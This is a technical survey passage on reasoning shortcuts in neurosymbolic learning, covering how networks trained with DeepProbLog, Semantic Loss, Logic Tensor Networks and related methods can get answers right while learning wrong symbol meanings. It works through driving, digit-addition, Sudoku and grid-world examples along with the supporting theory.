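Manhaeve and colleagues use a similar example to explain the calculation, without presenting it as a problem. A player wins by drawing a red ball or getting heads on at least one of two coins. The network outputs 0.9 for heads on the first coin and 0.2 for heads on the second, and the corresponding gradients are 0.4 and 0.05.

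For the image of the pedestrian, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks also favour "red light" by 0.7 to 0.4. In Abductive Learning, the rounded symbols are "red light" true and "pedestrian" false. These already explain "stop", so the reasoner corrects nothing. If the network then trains on its own output as a label, it goes further than the other two methods and learns to lower "pedestrian" on an image of a pedestrian.

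Suppose that training continued beyond the first step in this example and could adjust the two outputs for this image without affecting any other image. With many small steps on the probabilistic loss, "pedestrian" would reach about 0.52 when "red light" reached 0.9, and about 0.86 when "red light" reached 0.99. Both would eventually approach 1. The network would then detect the pedestrian correctly but also report a red light that isn't there, and no one could detect the mistake from a "stop" label.

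The outcome is different if the network has one output for each complete combination of symbols and the outputs must add up to 1. *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (2023) proves a winner-take-all theorem for a simple model of this kind. Among the outputs that the label allows, the one that starts with the highest probability ends up with all the probability.

In the example, a red light alone starts at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, a pedestrian alone at 0.12 and both together at 0.18, so the red light alone would win. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) argues that neurosymbolic systems avoid the effect described in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* because they compute the answer's probability from products of separate symbol probabilities. That fits the calculation above, where both symbols rise, but "red light" ends up wrong in both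 designs.

In real training, the network applies the same weights to many images, and images with other combinations of symbols may pull it back towards the right meaning. Still, nothing built into any of the four methods favours that meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed formally that certain reasoning shortcuts affect DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks alike, because these shortcuts arise mainly from the rules.

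### Early guesses that stick

*Curriculum Abductive Learning* warns that if the reasoner picks the wrong explanation, later rounds of the loop can reinforce it. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, studied how this happens in a version of the method that weights every explanation of the answer by its current probability and trains on the average. They show that this amounts to reducing the Semantic Loss step by step, so their results are also relevant to the probabilistic methods.

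In one experiment, Gao and Jiang trained a system to tell cats from birds in 24 photographs. The photographs came in groups of four, and the only labels were the number of cats in each group. Only one of the 9,216 labellings that match all the counts is right. All 96 training runs matched every count with high confidence, but 93 mislabelled at least one photograph. Gao and Jiang also started runs from the same initial network and varied only which combinations of predictions the training step changed fastest. Every variant settled on a different labelling, and two of these labellings typically disagreed on 10 of the 24 photographs.

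They also proved that the choice can become permanent if any two labellings that fit the answers differ in at least two places, as they do here. To change one label gradually, the network must pass through a point where it gives each of that label's two values a probability of one half. Whatever the other labels are, at most one of those values can fit the answers, so the total probability of fitting them is at most one half at that point. Once the total has risen above one half, training steps that keep increasing it can no longer change any label. The proof covers small, exact steps on fixed image features. In 288 continuations of the earlier runs, with altered training steps, no label changed after the total had passed one half.

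Ordinary training of a whole network showed the same sensitivity. With 1,024 photographs and identical counts, Gao and Jiang compared two standard optimisers, SGD and Adam, which turn gradients into weight changes in different ways. In all 28 pairs of runs where both runs matched every count, the two optimisers produced different labellings, typically differing on 90 photographs. A developer who changed only the optimiser would therefore get different symbols but see no change in how well the system fitted its training answers.

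Training sometimes failed even when only the true labels fitted all the counts. In this test, each photograph belonged to one pair showing the same kind of animal, whose count revealed both labels, and to eight mixed pairs, whose counts revealed only that one of the two animals was a cat. When the mixed pairs had 98% of the weight in the loss, 25 of 96 runs ended with every label reversed, but none did at 90%. Unlike a reasoning shortcut, this failure is visible in the answers, because the reversed labels give the wrong count for every pair of the same kind of animal.

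### Vacuous satisfaction

The car's "if and only if" rule works in both directions, but people often write weaker rules that work in only one, such as "if there is a pedestrian, then stop". In logic, such a rule is true whenever its condition is false, so a network can satisfy it on every image by never detecting a pedestrian, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

Suppose an image has no recorded answer, and the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.2 to its own answer, "stop". The rule fails only if there is a pedestrian and the car doesn't stop, so it holds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. The gradient of this probability is −0.8 for "pedestrian" and +0.6 for "stop", so training lowers the probability of a pedestrian faster than it raises the probability of stopping.

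Recorded answers don't solve this if the one-way rule is all that connects them to the symbol "pedestrian". An image labelled "stop" satisfies the rule whatever the symbol's value, so it has no effect. An image labelled "go" pushes "pedestrian" down, and nothing pushes it up. The two-way rule is better because "stop" then requires at least one symbol to be true, although "red light" could still be that symbol for every "stop" image, even those that show only a pedestrian.

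Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, used handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. They removed the labels from all images of a 6 and instead supplied the rule that if the network classifies an image as a 9 after a half turn, the original is a 6. With an earlier method called DL2, the network satisfied the rule by no longer classifying the rotated images as 9s, even when the originals were 6s.

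One remedy keeps track of how the network satisfies the rule. It rewrites "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q" and gives each half a weight, which training adjusts along with the network. For images of a 6, the weight gradually shifted to Q, as intended. The network classified 98.8% of these images correctly, about as well as one trained with all the labels.

Badreddine and colleagues offer a different safeguard for some rules, applying them only to cases that meet the condition. Suppose the condition holds in two cases out of three, and the conclusion's degree of truth is 0.7 in one and 0.8 in the other. The ordinary "if-then" formula counts the third case as fully true and gives an average of 0.83, whereas the restricted rule gives 0.75. But this requires knowing in advance which cases meet the condition, so it doesn't help when the condition is itself a learned symbol such as "pedestrian".

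Later work distinguishes vacuous satisfaction from reasoning shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls cases where a model meets the rules trivially "constraint satisfaction shortcuts", and says they are a particular problem when the rules provide most of the training signal. In the car example, a vacuous solution would leave "pedestrian" permanently off, which a developer could spot by checking how often the symbol is true. That check could miss a reasoning shortcut, because the symbol could switch on and off at a plausible rate but have the wrong meaning.

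### Some symbols are harder to learn than others

Rules can also make a network much worse at some symbols than at others. *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2024) studied this with pairs of handwritten digits, each pair labelled only with its larger digit. When all ten digits were equally common, zero was the hardest to learn. A pair containing a zero and a 7 is labelled 7, but the label would be the same if the zero were any other digit up to 7. The label identifies a zero for certain only when both digits are zero, which happens in one pair in a hundred.

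Every digit was equally common here, so the network learned some digits worse than others because of the rule, not because of uneven data, the usual cause. Wang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error rate for each digit, given how often the network gets the answers wrong. The limit depends on the rule and on how common each digit is. If the ten answers, rather than the digits, are equally common, a tenth of the pairs must be two zeros, so about 32% of all digits are zeros, and zero becomes the easiest digit to learn.

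The same reasoning suggests a partial remedy, which is to estimate how common each hidden symbol is from how often each answer occurs, and then steer training towards those proportions. When the answer was the largest of three digits, this raised average accuracy from 84% with Semantic Loss to 96%. With five digits, accuracy stayed at about 60%.

The car's rule could produce a similar imbalance. A pedestrian affects the answer only when there is no red light. Suppose nine in ten pedestrians in the training images are crossing in front of a red light. The car would have to stop in those images anyway, so only the remaining tenth would train the network to detect pedestrians. Those are also the cases in which detecting a pedestrian matters most.

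## How can the answers be right when the symbols are wrong?

In a reasoning shortcut, the network learns an unintended meaning for at least one symbol, yet its answers on the training task are correct and never break a rule. Its developers therefore see no wrong answers that would reveal the problem, whereas a network that is bad at detecting pedestrians will sometimes answer incorrectly.

### Two sums and a wrong reading

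The simplest examples come from adding handwritten digits, where the rule is that the answer equals the sum of the two digits. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues use a training set of two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A network that recognises all four digits fits both labels. So does a network that reads every 2 as a 4, every 3 as a 1, every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6:

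| Images | True sum | In the training set? | What the second network computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 9 | yes | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | yes | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 4 and 2 | 6 | no | 3 + 4 = 7 |

Training compares only the sums, so it doesn't favor the first network over the second. There are 60 ways of reading the four digits that fit both labels, and only one of them is right. The last row would expose this particular shortcut, but only if someone tested the network on a pair missing from its training data.

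A shortcut can also merge two digits into one. Suppose the training examples are 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1 gets both sums right, but renaming its outputs could not separate the 0s from the 2s. This example comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023). The paper describes a loose consensus at the time that the rules themselves ensured good symbols, and that any problems were "learning artifacts".

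The formal definition, from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, treats the problem as part of what training optimises. Let $\mathcal{L}(p)$ be the average log probability that a system with perception network $p$ assigns to the recorded answers, which is what DeepProbLog maximises. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = \max_{p'} \mathcal{L}(p') \quad \text{and} \quad p(c \mid \text{image}) \neq p^*(c \mid \text{image}) \ \text{ for some image}$$

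Here $p'$ ranges over all the networks that training could produce, and $p^*$ gives the true symbols. Marconato and colleagues included the first condition because better training can in principle correct any symbol error that lowers the score, but not errors that remain when the score is at its maximum. Real networks never quite reach the maximum, so experimenters look for networks that produce very good answers but poor symbols.

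Machine-learning researchers also use "shortcut" to mean a network's reliance on a coincidence in its data, such as a watermark that appears mostly on photographs of one class. A reasoning shortcut can arise without such a coincidence, because the rule itself can be ambiguous.

### The car and the ambulance

The car's rule is ambiguous in this way because it treats "pedestrian" and "red light" identically. A network that labels every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian therefore stops the car whenever it should. More data of the same kind would not correct the swap, even if the training images covered every combination of lights and pedestrians.

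Now the builders move the perception network into an ambulance and give it a new rule for emergencies: go unless there is a pedestrian.

| On the road | Symbols from the swapped network | Car | Ambulance with correct symbols | Ambulance with swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | go | go | go |
| Red light only | pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | stop | **go** |
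| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The ambulance waits at an empty junction and drives at a person in the road. The new rule is correct and the reasoner applies it correctly, but the symbols it receives are wrong. The same error was already present in the car, where it didn't affect the answers.

Even with a partial swap, where the network reported pedestrians as red lights and never reported "pedestrian" at all, the ambulance would not stop for them in an emergency.

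### Shortcuts in trained networks

These examples show only that a network could learn a shortcut. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks do learn shortcuts when trained with DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss or Logic Tensor Networks.

The first task had no perception problem, because the network received three bits and could have copied them as its three output bits. The answer was 1 if an odd number of the output bits were 1. The training data included all eight combinations. The researchers kept training new networks until they had 30 for each method that fitted the answers almost perfectly, and all of these networks had learned a shortcut.

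They repeated this with the sum of two handwritten digits, again with every combination of digits in the training data. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks, 82.9% of those trained with Semantic Loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. A network that receives both images at once can, for example, swap the left and right digits. When the researchers made the networks process each image separately, no shortcuts appeared in either task.

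Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then mistake even digits for odd ones and odd digits for even ones and still get the sums right. In another task, the training data contained three pairs of digits, and the networks learned either their sums or their products. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a network's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

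| Method | Even-odd sums: answers | Even-odd sums: symbols | Three pairs, sums: answers | Three pairs, sums: symbols | Three pairs, products: answers | Three pairs, products: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 78.1 |

Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10 on the symbols, so a score near zero on the even-odd task can't come from merely failing to tell the digits apart. These networks consistently mislabelled them. Not every cell fits the strict definition, since DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also got many of the sums wrong in the three-pair task. The products left less room for wrong symbols, but Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks still never recognised one of the digits correctly.

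The study's evidence from real photographs comes from BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset behind the simplified car example. The full version has 21 true-or-false symbols, and the system must decide which of four actions are possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The researchers compared DeepProbLog trained on answers alone with two versions that also used labels for the symbols:

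| How DeepProbLog got its symbols | Answers (F1) | Symbols (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Trained on answers and symbols together | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Trained on symbols only, with the rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Of the three versions, the one with the worst symbols gave the best answers, so a developer who checked only the answers would have chosen it. For some actions, its network produced the same combination of symbols for every training image in which that action was correct.

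Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4 and 100. Even when trained with symbol labels, the network reached only about 60, because the images are hard and some of the annotations are poor. For instance, in many scenes where a left turn was possible, the annotators had marked as absent the symbols needed to justify it. The difference of about 21 points between training with and without symbol labels is more informative than the full gap. The answer score of 71.4 is also far below the maximum that the formal definition of a shortcut requires, so the errors are a mixture of misgrounding and ordinary misreading.

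### rsbench and the ambulance test

BDD-OIA is a fixed collection of photographs, so researchers can't use it to stage an emergency. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces a synthetic replacement, SDD-OIA, which generates three-dimensional traffic scenes in which the experimenter chooses the lights, pedestrians and obstacles. SDD-OIA is part of rsbench, a suite of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks with true labels for the symbols, so researchers can score the symbols as well as the answers.

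They trained each system ten times on three of the tasks. One was the even-odd addition. Another, Kand-Logic, shows two pictures that each contain three coloured shapes, and the system has to decide whether both fit the same pattern, such as "all the same colour" or "exactly two of the same shape". A network can confuse colour with shape here whenever either would justify the right answer. The third was SDD-OIA, and after training on it the researchers changed the rules to let an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency. These are the average F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

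| Task | DeepProbLog: answers | DeepProbLog: symbols | Logic Tensor Networks: answers | Logic Tensor Networks: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd addition | 94 | 6 | 66 | 5 |
| Kand-Logic | 87 | 25 | 77 | 35 |
| SDD-OIA, original rules | 80 | 49 | 82 | 46 |
| SDD-OIA, ambulance rules | 62 | – | 72 | – |

In the even-odd task, DeepProbLog merged several digits and used only about half of the ten, but it still got most of the sums right.

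The ambulance test comes closest to the accident in the thought experiment. Both systems got noticeably worse when only the rules changed, which should not happen to a system with correct symbols. But the scores are averages over all four actions, so they don't show how often the ambulance would have driven at a pedestrian. The symbols were also wrong for more than one reason, and misreadings would have lowered the scores too. An ordinary network without rules dropped from 93 to 47, while one built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, dropped only from 90 to 81.

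rsbench can't show how common shortcuts are in practice, because Bortolotti and colleagues chose its tasks precisely because they provably allow them. The suite even includes a program that counts the shortcuts a task permits before anyone trains a network. Most of the other evidence has the same limitation. Adding digits and computing parity are useful because researchers can work out every possible shortcut, but nobody would build a product around either task, and the even-odd data leave out 84 of the 100 pairs by design. BDD-OIA has real images and realistic rules, but it is one dataset, and the experiments on it measured test scores rather than the behaviour of a vehicle. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues concedes that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. The case for expecting them there rests on the argument that any sufficiently ambiguous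 rule allows them, and on how readily networks learned them when they could.

### The gem and the pickaxe

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions and learns from the rewards they earn instead of from recorded answers. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses a small grid world, inspired by the game Minecraft, that contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a cell of lava. The agent starts with a logical description of its task, such as visiting certain items in a certain order, but no information about what the items look like.

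The rules are written as an automaton, a diagram of stages that tracks how much of the task is complete. At each step, a network turns the current image into probabilities for five symbols, one for each item and one for an empty cell. These probabilities move the automaton from stage to stage. Each stage has its own reward, which is higher for stages closer to the end of the task. Every 120 episodes, training adjusts the network so that the rewards the automaton predicts match those the agent received.

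The agents did well on reward, the usual measure. Over 10,000 episodes, they earned nearly as much as agents that had the correct symbols from the start, especially in an easier version where the network received the agent's coordinates instead of an image. They generally did much better than agents without the logical description.

But high rewards don't show that the symbols are right. If the task is to visit the pickaxe and the gem in any order, the agent earns the same reward whichever it reaches first. Umili and colleagues wrote a program to find every reassignment of the symbols that would leave all possible rewards unchanged. For this kind of task, 54 of the 3,125 possible assignments do so, including the correct one. Half of them swap the two items, and the other half get those two right but may confuse the symbols the task doesn't mention. If the agent has to visit the items in a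 fixed order, swapping them changes the rewards, so only 27 assignments remain. Across the eight tasks they studied, the number of such assignments ranged from 4 to 54.

These counts describe what the rewards permit, not how many trained agents swapped the gem and the pickaxe. The reward curves don't show this either, because an agent with swapped symbols would get the same reward. The swap would show up if someone reused the network for a task that needed only the pickaxe, because the agent would fetch the gem instead.

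### SATNet and the labels that leaked

Even when a system's symbols are right, it may not have learned them from the answers. *SATNet* (2019) introduced a neural-network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Its most striking result was on visual Sudoku, where the system receives a picture of a partly filled grid and must output the completed grid. The system was not given the rules of Sudoku or, apparently, labels for the digits in the picture.

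It solved 63.2% of the test puzzles, close to the expected limit of about 75%. A puzzle has 36.2 filled cells on average, and a good digit classifier is right about 99.2% of the time, so the chance of reading every digit correctly is about $0.992^{36.2}$, or 75%. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The system seemed to have learned the rules and the meaning of its symbols together, from only puzzles and their solutions.

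Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, went through the published code and found that the digit labels had been getting in after all. The loss compared the system's output with the solution in all 81 cells, including the ones that were already filled in:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{filled cells}} \text{error} \; + \sum_{\text{empty cells}} \text{error}$$

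This is harmless when the input is a grid of numbers. SATNet passes the filled cells through unchanged, so they always match the solution and the first sum is zero. When the input is a picture, SATNet passes through the perception network's guess about each digit, and the first sum compares every guess with the correct digit. This comparison amounts to symbol supervision, so training taught the network to read digits directly, although the system was supposed to work them out from the puzzles.

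Chang and colleagues removed the first sum and trained the system ten times. It solved 0.0% of the puzzles in both the training and test sets, and its digit classifier never did better than chance. Test accuracy on the version of Sudoku without pictures stayed at 97.6%. So SATNet could learn the rules of Sudoku from symbols, but it couldn't learn what the symbols meant.

Even with the leak, eight of the ten runs with the original code failed completely. In the two that worked, the network first learned to classify digits from the leaked labels, and the system began to solve puzzles only after that. Chang and colleagues also tried a far easier test, in which the system had to recognise a single digit and learn which of ten outputs went with it. Some configurations still did no better than chance, although careful tuning raised accuracy to 99%.

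The 2026 overview lists SATNet among the systems in which researchers have found reasoning shortcuts, but its failure on visual Sudoku was not a case of right answers from wrong symbols. Without the leaked labels, SATNet got both the symbols and the answers wrong. A later repair got visual Sudoku working without the leak. The episode shows that a good score on the final task can easily hide where the symbols got their meaning. Evidence of the leak was in the public code, in a line of the loss function that had no effect on the original, purely symbolic task.

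### Are correct answers enough?

If the car always stops when it should, it is fair to ask why the meaning of its symbols matters. Marconato and colleagues accept much of this objection, writing that reasoning shortcuts are not an issue where accurate, rule-abiding answers are the only goal. The meaning may not matter, for example, in a factory that sorts parts into two bins with the same camera and rule for years.

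The objection depends on the task staying the same and the inputs remaining like those in training. The digit shortcut fails when the task changes from sums to products, since it would multiply 3 by 6 instead of 4 by 5. It also fails on a new kind of input, such as a 4 next to a 2. The driving shortcut is more robust because it gives the right answer for every combination of pedestrians and lights, so it does no harm unless the rule changes.

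Giving the ambulance its own training data would help the network separate the symbols for pedestrians and red lights, because the recorded answers from emergencies would differ between the two. But one of the main reasons for building the system in two stages was to let people change the rules without retraining the network. If every new rule needs a new set of labelled images, the symbols offer little advantage over an ordinary network.

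Further training can also extend this confusion to new symbols. In another of the overview's examples, developers teach the car's network a new symbol, "stop sign", and a rule that the car must stop for one. The new symbol leads to the same answer as the two that the network already confuses, so the network may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing, and the car would still stop at every stop sign.

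Explanations are wrong even if the task stays the same. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its record would still give a red light as the reason, which would mislead anyone who later relies on it.

Formal verification is the most worrying case, because people use it when they want more than test results. A verification tool could try to prove that the ambulance with the swapped network never drives on when "pedestrian" is true. The proof would succeed, because "pedestrian" is true in this network when there is a red light, and the ambulance does stop for red lights.

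## When do rules and correct answers fix what the symbols mean?

It is sometimes possible to show, before training any network, that a task has no reasoning shortcuts. If only one reading of the symbols is compatible with the rules and the training answers, a network that gets every answer right must have learned that reading. If several are compatible, the network may have learned an unintended one, and correct training answers can't reveal this.

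### Counting the readings that fit

The car's rule uses two symbols, "red light" and "pedestrian", so there are four kinds of scene: neither, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. If a network always reports the same thing for the same kind of scene, its behaviour can be described by a relabelling α, which maps each true kind of scene to a reported one. The swapped network from the ambulance example reports a lone pedestrian as a lone red light and vice versa. A network could report each of the four kinds as any of the four, so there are $4^4 = 256$ relabellings.

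A relabelling fits if the rule gives the same answer for the reported scene as for the true one, in every kind of scene that occurs in the training data. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved a formula for the number that fit. Subtracting the correct one gives the number of shortcuts:

$$\text{shortcuts} = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1$$

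Here $g$ is a true combination of symbols, $\beta(g)$ is the answer the rules give for it, and the term in braces is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

For the car, a network must label an empty scene as empty, because no other label leads to "go". It can label each of the other three scenes as any of the three, because they all lead to "stop". That makes $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ relabellings that give the correct answers, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, if $M$ combinations share an answer and all of them occur in the data, they multiply the count by $M^M$. Adding "green light", which the rule doesn't use, raises the count from 27 to $2^2 \times 6^6 = 186{,}624$.

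Four things determine the count: the rules, the combinations that the training data cover, the loss, and the relabellings that the network is able to learn. Changing them one at a time in the two-symbol example gives these results:

| Version of the task | Relabellings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 26 |
| Rules: a pedestrian requires "brake hard", a red light alone requires "stop at the line" | 4 | 3 |
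| Coverage: no training image shows both a pedestrian and a red light | 36 | 35 |
| Loss: training also penalises reporting two different scenes as the same one | 6 | 5 |
| Network: it reads each symbol from a separate part of the image | 1 | 0 |

More specific answers help because fewer scenes share each one, but poorer coverage hurts because the network can then report the missing scene as anything. The last row assumes that the part of the image with the traffic signal never shows a pedestrian and the part with the road never shows a signal. The network then cannot confuse the two symbols, even though the rule still treats them identically.

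Realistic tasks have far larger counts. For the full driving dataset, BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues derived a product whose value has more than 900 digits, even though they treated the symbols for going forward or stopping, turning left, and turning right as three separate groups.

### Exclusive-or on two bits

The exclusive-or of two bits is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. It has four possible inputs, so there are $4^4 = 256$ relabellings. The pairs 00 and 11 share the answer 0, so a network can report each of them as either and still answer correctly, which gives four possibilities. The pairs 01 and 10 share the answer 1 and give another four. So $4 \times 4 = 16$ relabellings give the correct answer for every input, and 15 of them are shortcuts because they misreport at least one pair.

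Marconato and colleagues give an example in which the network labels both equal pairs as 00 and both unequal pairs as 01. The first symbol is then always 0, and the second is the answer. The network has computed the exclusive-or by itself and passes the result through a symbol meant to represent the second bit.

That is possible only if the network sees both bits at once. If one shared network reads each bit separately, it can learn just four things:

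| What the network does | Reads 0 as | Reads 1 as | Fits every answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads correctly | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Flips the bit | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Always outputs 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Flipping both bits doesn't change whether they match, so one shortcut remains. With three bits, this shortcut fails because flipping every bit changes the answer. The answer for 000 is 0, but a network that flipped each bit would report 111, which has an odd number of 1s and therefore the answer 1. This is why reading the bits separately removed every shortcut in the three-bit experiment.

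Adding the digits in two images is similar. If a network reads both images together, more than 10^78 relabellings fit the correct sums. If it reads each image separately, a pair of images showing the same digit is enough to settle that digit's value. For example, if the sum is 6, both digits must be 3.

The even-odd version of the task leaves out all such pairs, so reading the images separately isn't enough. Its even digits occur only in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. Once the network has settled on a reading for 8, these sums determine its readings of the other four even digits, and six readings of 8 keep all of them between 0 and 9. The odd digits also have six possibilities, so 36 relabellings fit and 35 are shortcuts. (The 2023 paper states 49, but its own equations have 36 solutions.) In 25 of the 35, the network misreads all ten digits. Only one gives every digit a different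 reading, and it exchanges even digits with odd ones:

| True digit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The near-zero symbol scores in the experiments on this task are therefore much less surprising than they look. Marconato and colleagues report that, in the experiment with three products, 2 was the digit that Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never recognised. The count also explains this result. The only training product that contained a 2 was 0 × 2 = 0, and zero times any digit is zero, so the answers carried no information about what a 2 was.

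### Why unlimited data may not help

More training data may not fix what the symbols mean, although it usually brings a network closer to the truth. In the formula, the number of relabellings that fit depends on which combinations of symbols occur in the data, not on how often they occur. The same 27 relabellings fit however many images of the car's four scenes there are.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Marconato and colleagues show that the meaning of the symbols is not identifiable when the network can learn any map from images to symbols and different combinations of symbols lead to the same answer. The network gets the best possible score if its answers are correct, even if it reports one combination in place of another with the same answer.

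The formula leaves out networks that split their probability between symbols, for instance between "red light" and "pedestrian". With probabilistic methods, if two relabellings fit, any mixture of them also fits, so a single shortcut implies infinitely many. DeepProbLog can't express all of them, however, because it treats the symbols as independent. If the count is zero, a 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues include in their overview, rules out these mixed shortcuts as well. The theorem requires that when a network splits its probability between two combinations with different answers, the system is always less certain of its answer than if the network had put all its probability on one. DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss meet this requirement, and so do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable formulas for "and" and "or".

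Yang and colleagues reached a related result in 2024 through learning theory. They defined the knowledge complexity of a set of rules as the average number of symbol combinations that a recorded answer rules out:

$$\text{KC} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[\text{number of combinations } c \text{ for which } (c, \text{answer}) \text{ violates } K\big]$$

The car's three symbols have eight possible combinations. "Go" rules out six of them and "stop" rules out two, so the knowledge complexity is 4 if the images are split evenly between the two labels. The maximum is 7, when every recorded answer leaves just one combination. According to Marconato and colleagues' explanation of the theorem, whenever the value is below the maximum, some network has zero loss on the answers and an arbitrarily large loss on the symbols.

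The theorem proves that such a network exists, but training may not find it. It also assumes that the network can learn any map. Digit addition has a knowledge complexity well below the maximum, since ten different pairs add up to 9, yet a network that reads each digit separately has no shortcuts if the training data cover every pair. Rules with low knowledge complexity can therefore allow shortcuts, but a suitable restriction on the network sometimes removes them.

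### When a low answer error forces a low symbol error

Real networks make some mistakes and learn from a limited number of examples. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, asked when few wrong answers guarantee few wrong symbols under these conditions. In their basic setting, each training example has $M$ items, such as two images of digits, drawn independently from the same distribution. One classifier assigns a symbol to each item separately, and a known rule computes the answer from the symbols.

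They found that one condition is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution of items: if all $M$ items are the same, the answer must reveal what they are. Addition and multiplication both meet this condition. For example, two 3s add up to 6 and two 4s to 8. Exclusive-or on two bits doesn't meet it, because 00 and 11 have the same answer, and a classifier that mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 still gets every answer right.

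To see why the condition works, suppose a network misreads some 3s as 8s, and these misread 3s make up a share $q$ of all digits. Since the digits in a pair are independent, a share $q^2$ of pairs consists of two misread 3s, and the system gives their sum as 16 instead of 6. The error can't hide, because at least $q^2$ of the answers are wrong. The same argument applies to every other confusion, and leads to the general bound

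$$\text{symbol error} \le O\big((\text{answer error})^{1/M}\big)$$

as the answer error approaches zero.

This guarantee can be weak. With two digits there are 90 possible confusions, and the bound on the symbol error is about 9.5 times the square root of the answer error. Guaranteeing that fewer than 1% of digits are wrong therefore requires an answer error below about one in 900,000.

Addition does much better because it also meets a second condition, that changing one particular item always changes the answer. A single misread digit always makes the sum wrong. If 1% of the sums are wrong, at most 1% of pairs contain exactly one misread digit, so only about 0.5% of digits are misread. The first argument rules out the other possibility, that nearly all digits are misread. Multiplication fails the second condition because misreading one digit doesn't change the product when the other is zero.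 The larger-digit task from the earlier experiments also fails it, which is why zero was so hard to learn there, although in principle the answers determine it.

The conditions also affect how much data the guarantee requires. With $c$ possible symbols, $M$ inputs per example and a target error of $\epsilon$, the main factor in Wang and colleagues' bound is $c^{2M-2}/\epsilon^M$ under the first condition alone and $1/\epsilon$ under both. For three digits and a target error of 1%, this factor is 10 billion for products and 100 for sums, before multiplying by further terms. These are worst-case figures, and a network may well need far fewer examples.

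The guarantee depends on drawing the items independently. The even-odd task's rule is ordinary addition, which meets both conditions, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the task's designers selected the pairs so that identical digits never occur together. The basic result doesn't cover the car either, because "pedestrian" and "red light" are different questions about one image rather than separate items. Wang and colleagues extend the theory to several classifiers for different kinds of item, but Marconato and colleagues list networks that don't process their inputs separately as an open problem.

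He and Li described the boundary more directly in 2025. They turn a task into a constraint satisfaction problem, a puzzle whose solution is a set of values that meets given conditions. According to Marconato and colleagues, He and Li proved that the symbols are learnable if and only if the puzzle has exactly one solution. If it has several, the amount they disagree limits how much symbol error can remain with unlimited data. A task whose solutions differ only on a rare symbol can therefore leave much less error than one with a bit-flip, which reverses every symbol. Their analysis covers errors on the kinds of input that occur in training, whereas the counting formula also includes relabellings that go wrong only on combinations missing from the data.

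### Checking a task before training

Counting relabellings by hand soon becomes impossible, because their number grows doubly exponentially with the number of symbols. The rsbench suite's counting program, countrss, represents each relabelling as a grid of zeros and ones that records which reported value goes with which true value. It then builds a logical formula whose solutions are the relabellings that leave every training answer unchanged. Another program, ApproxMC, estimates the number of solutions and, with high probability, comes within a chosen margin of the true number.

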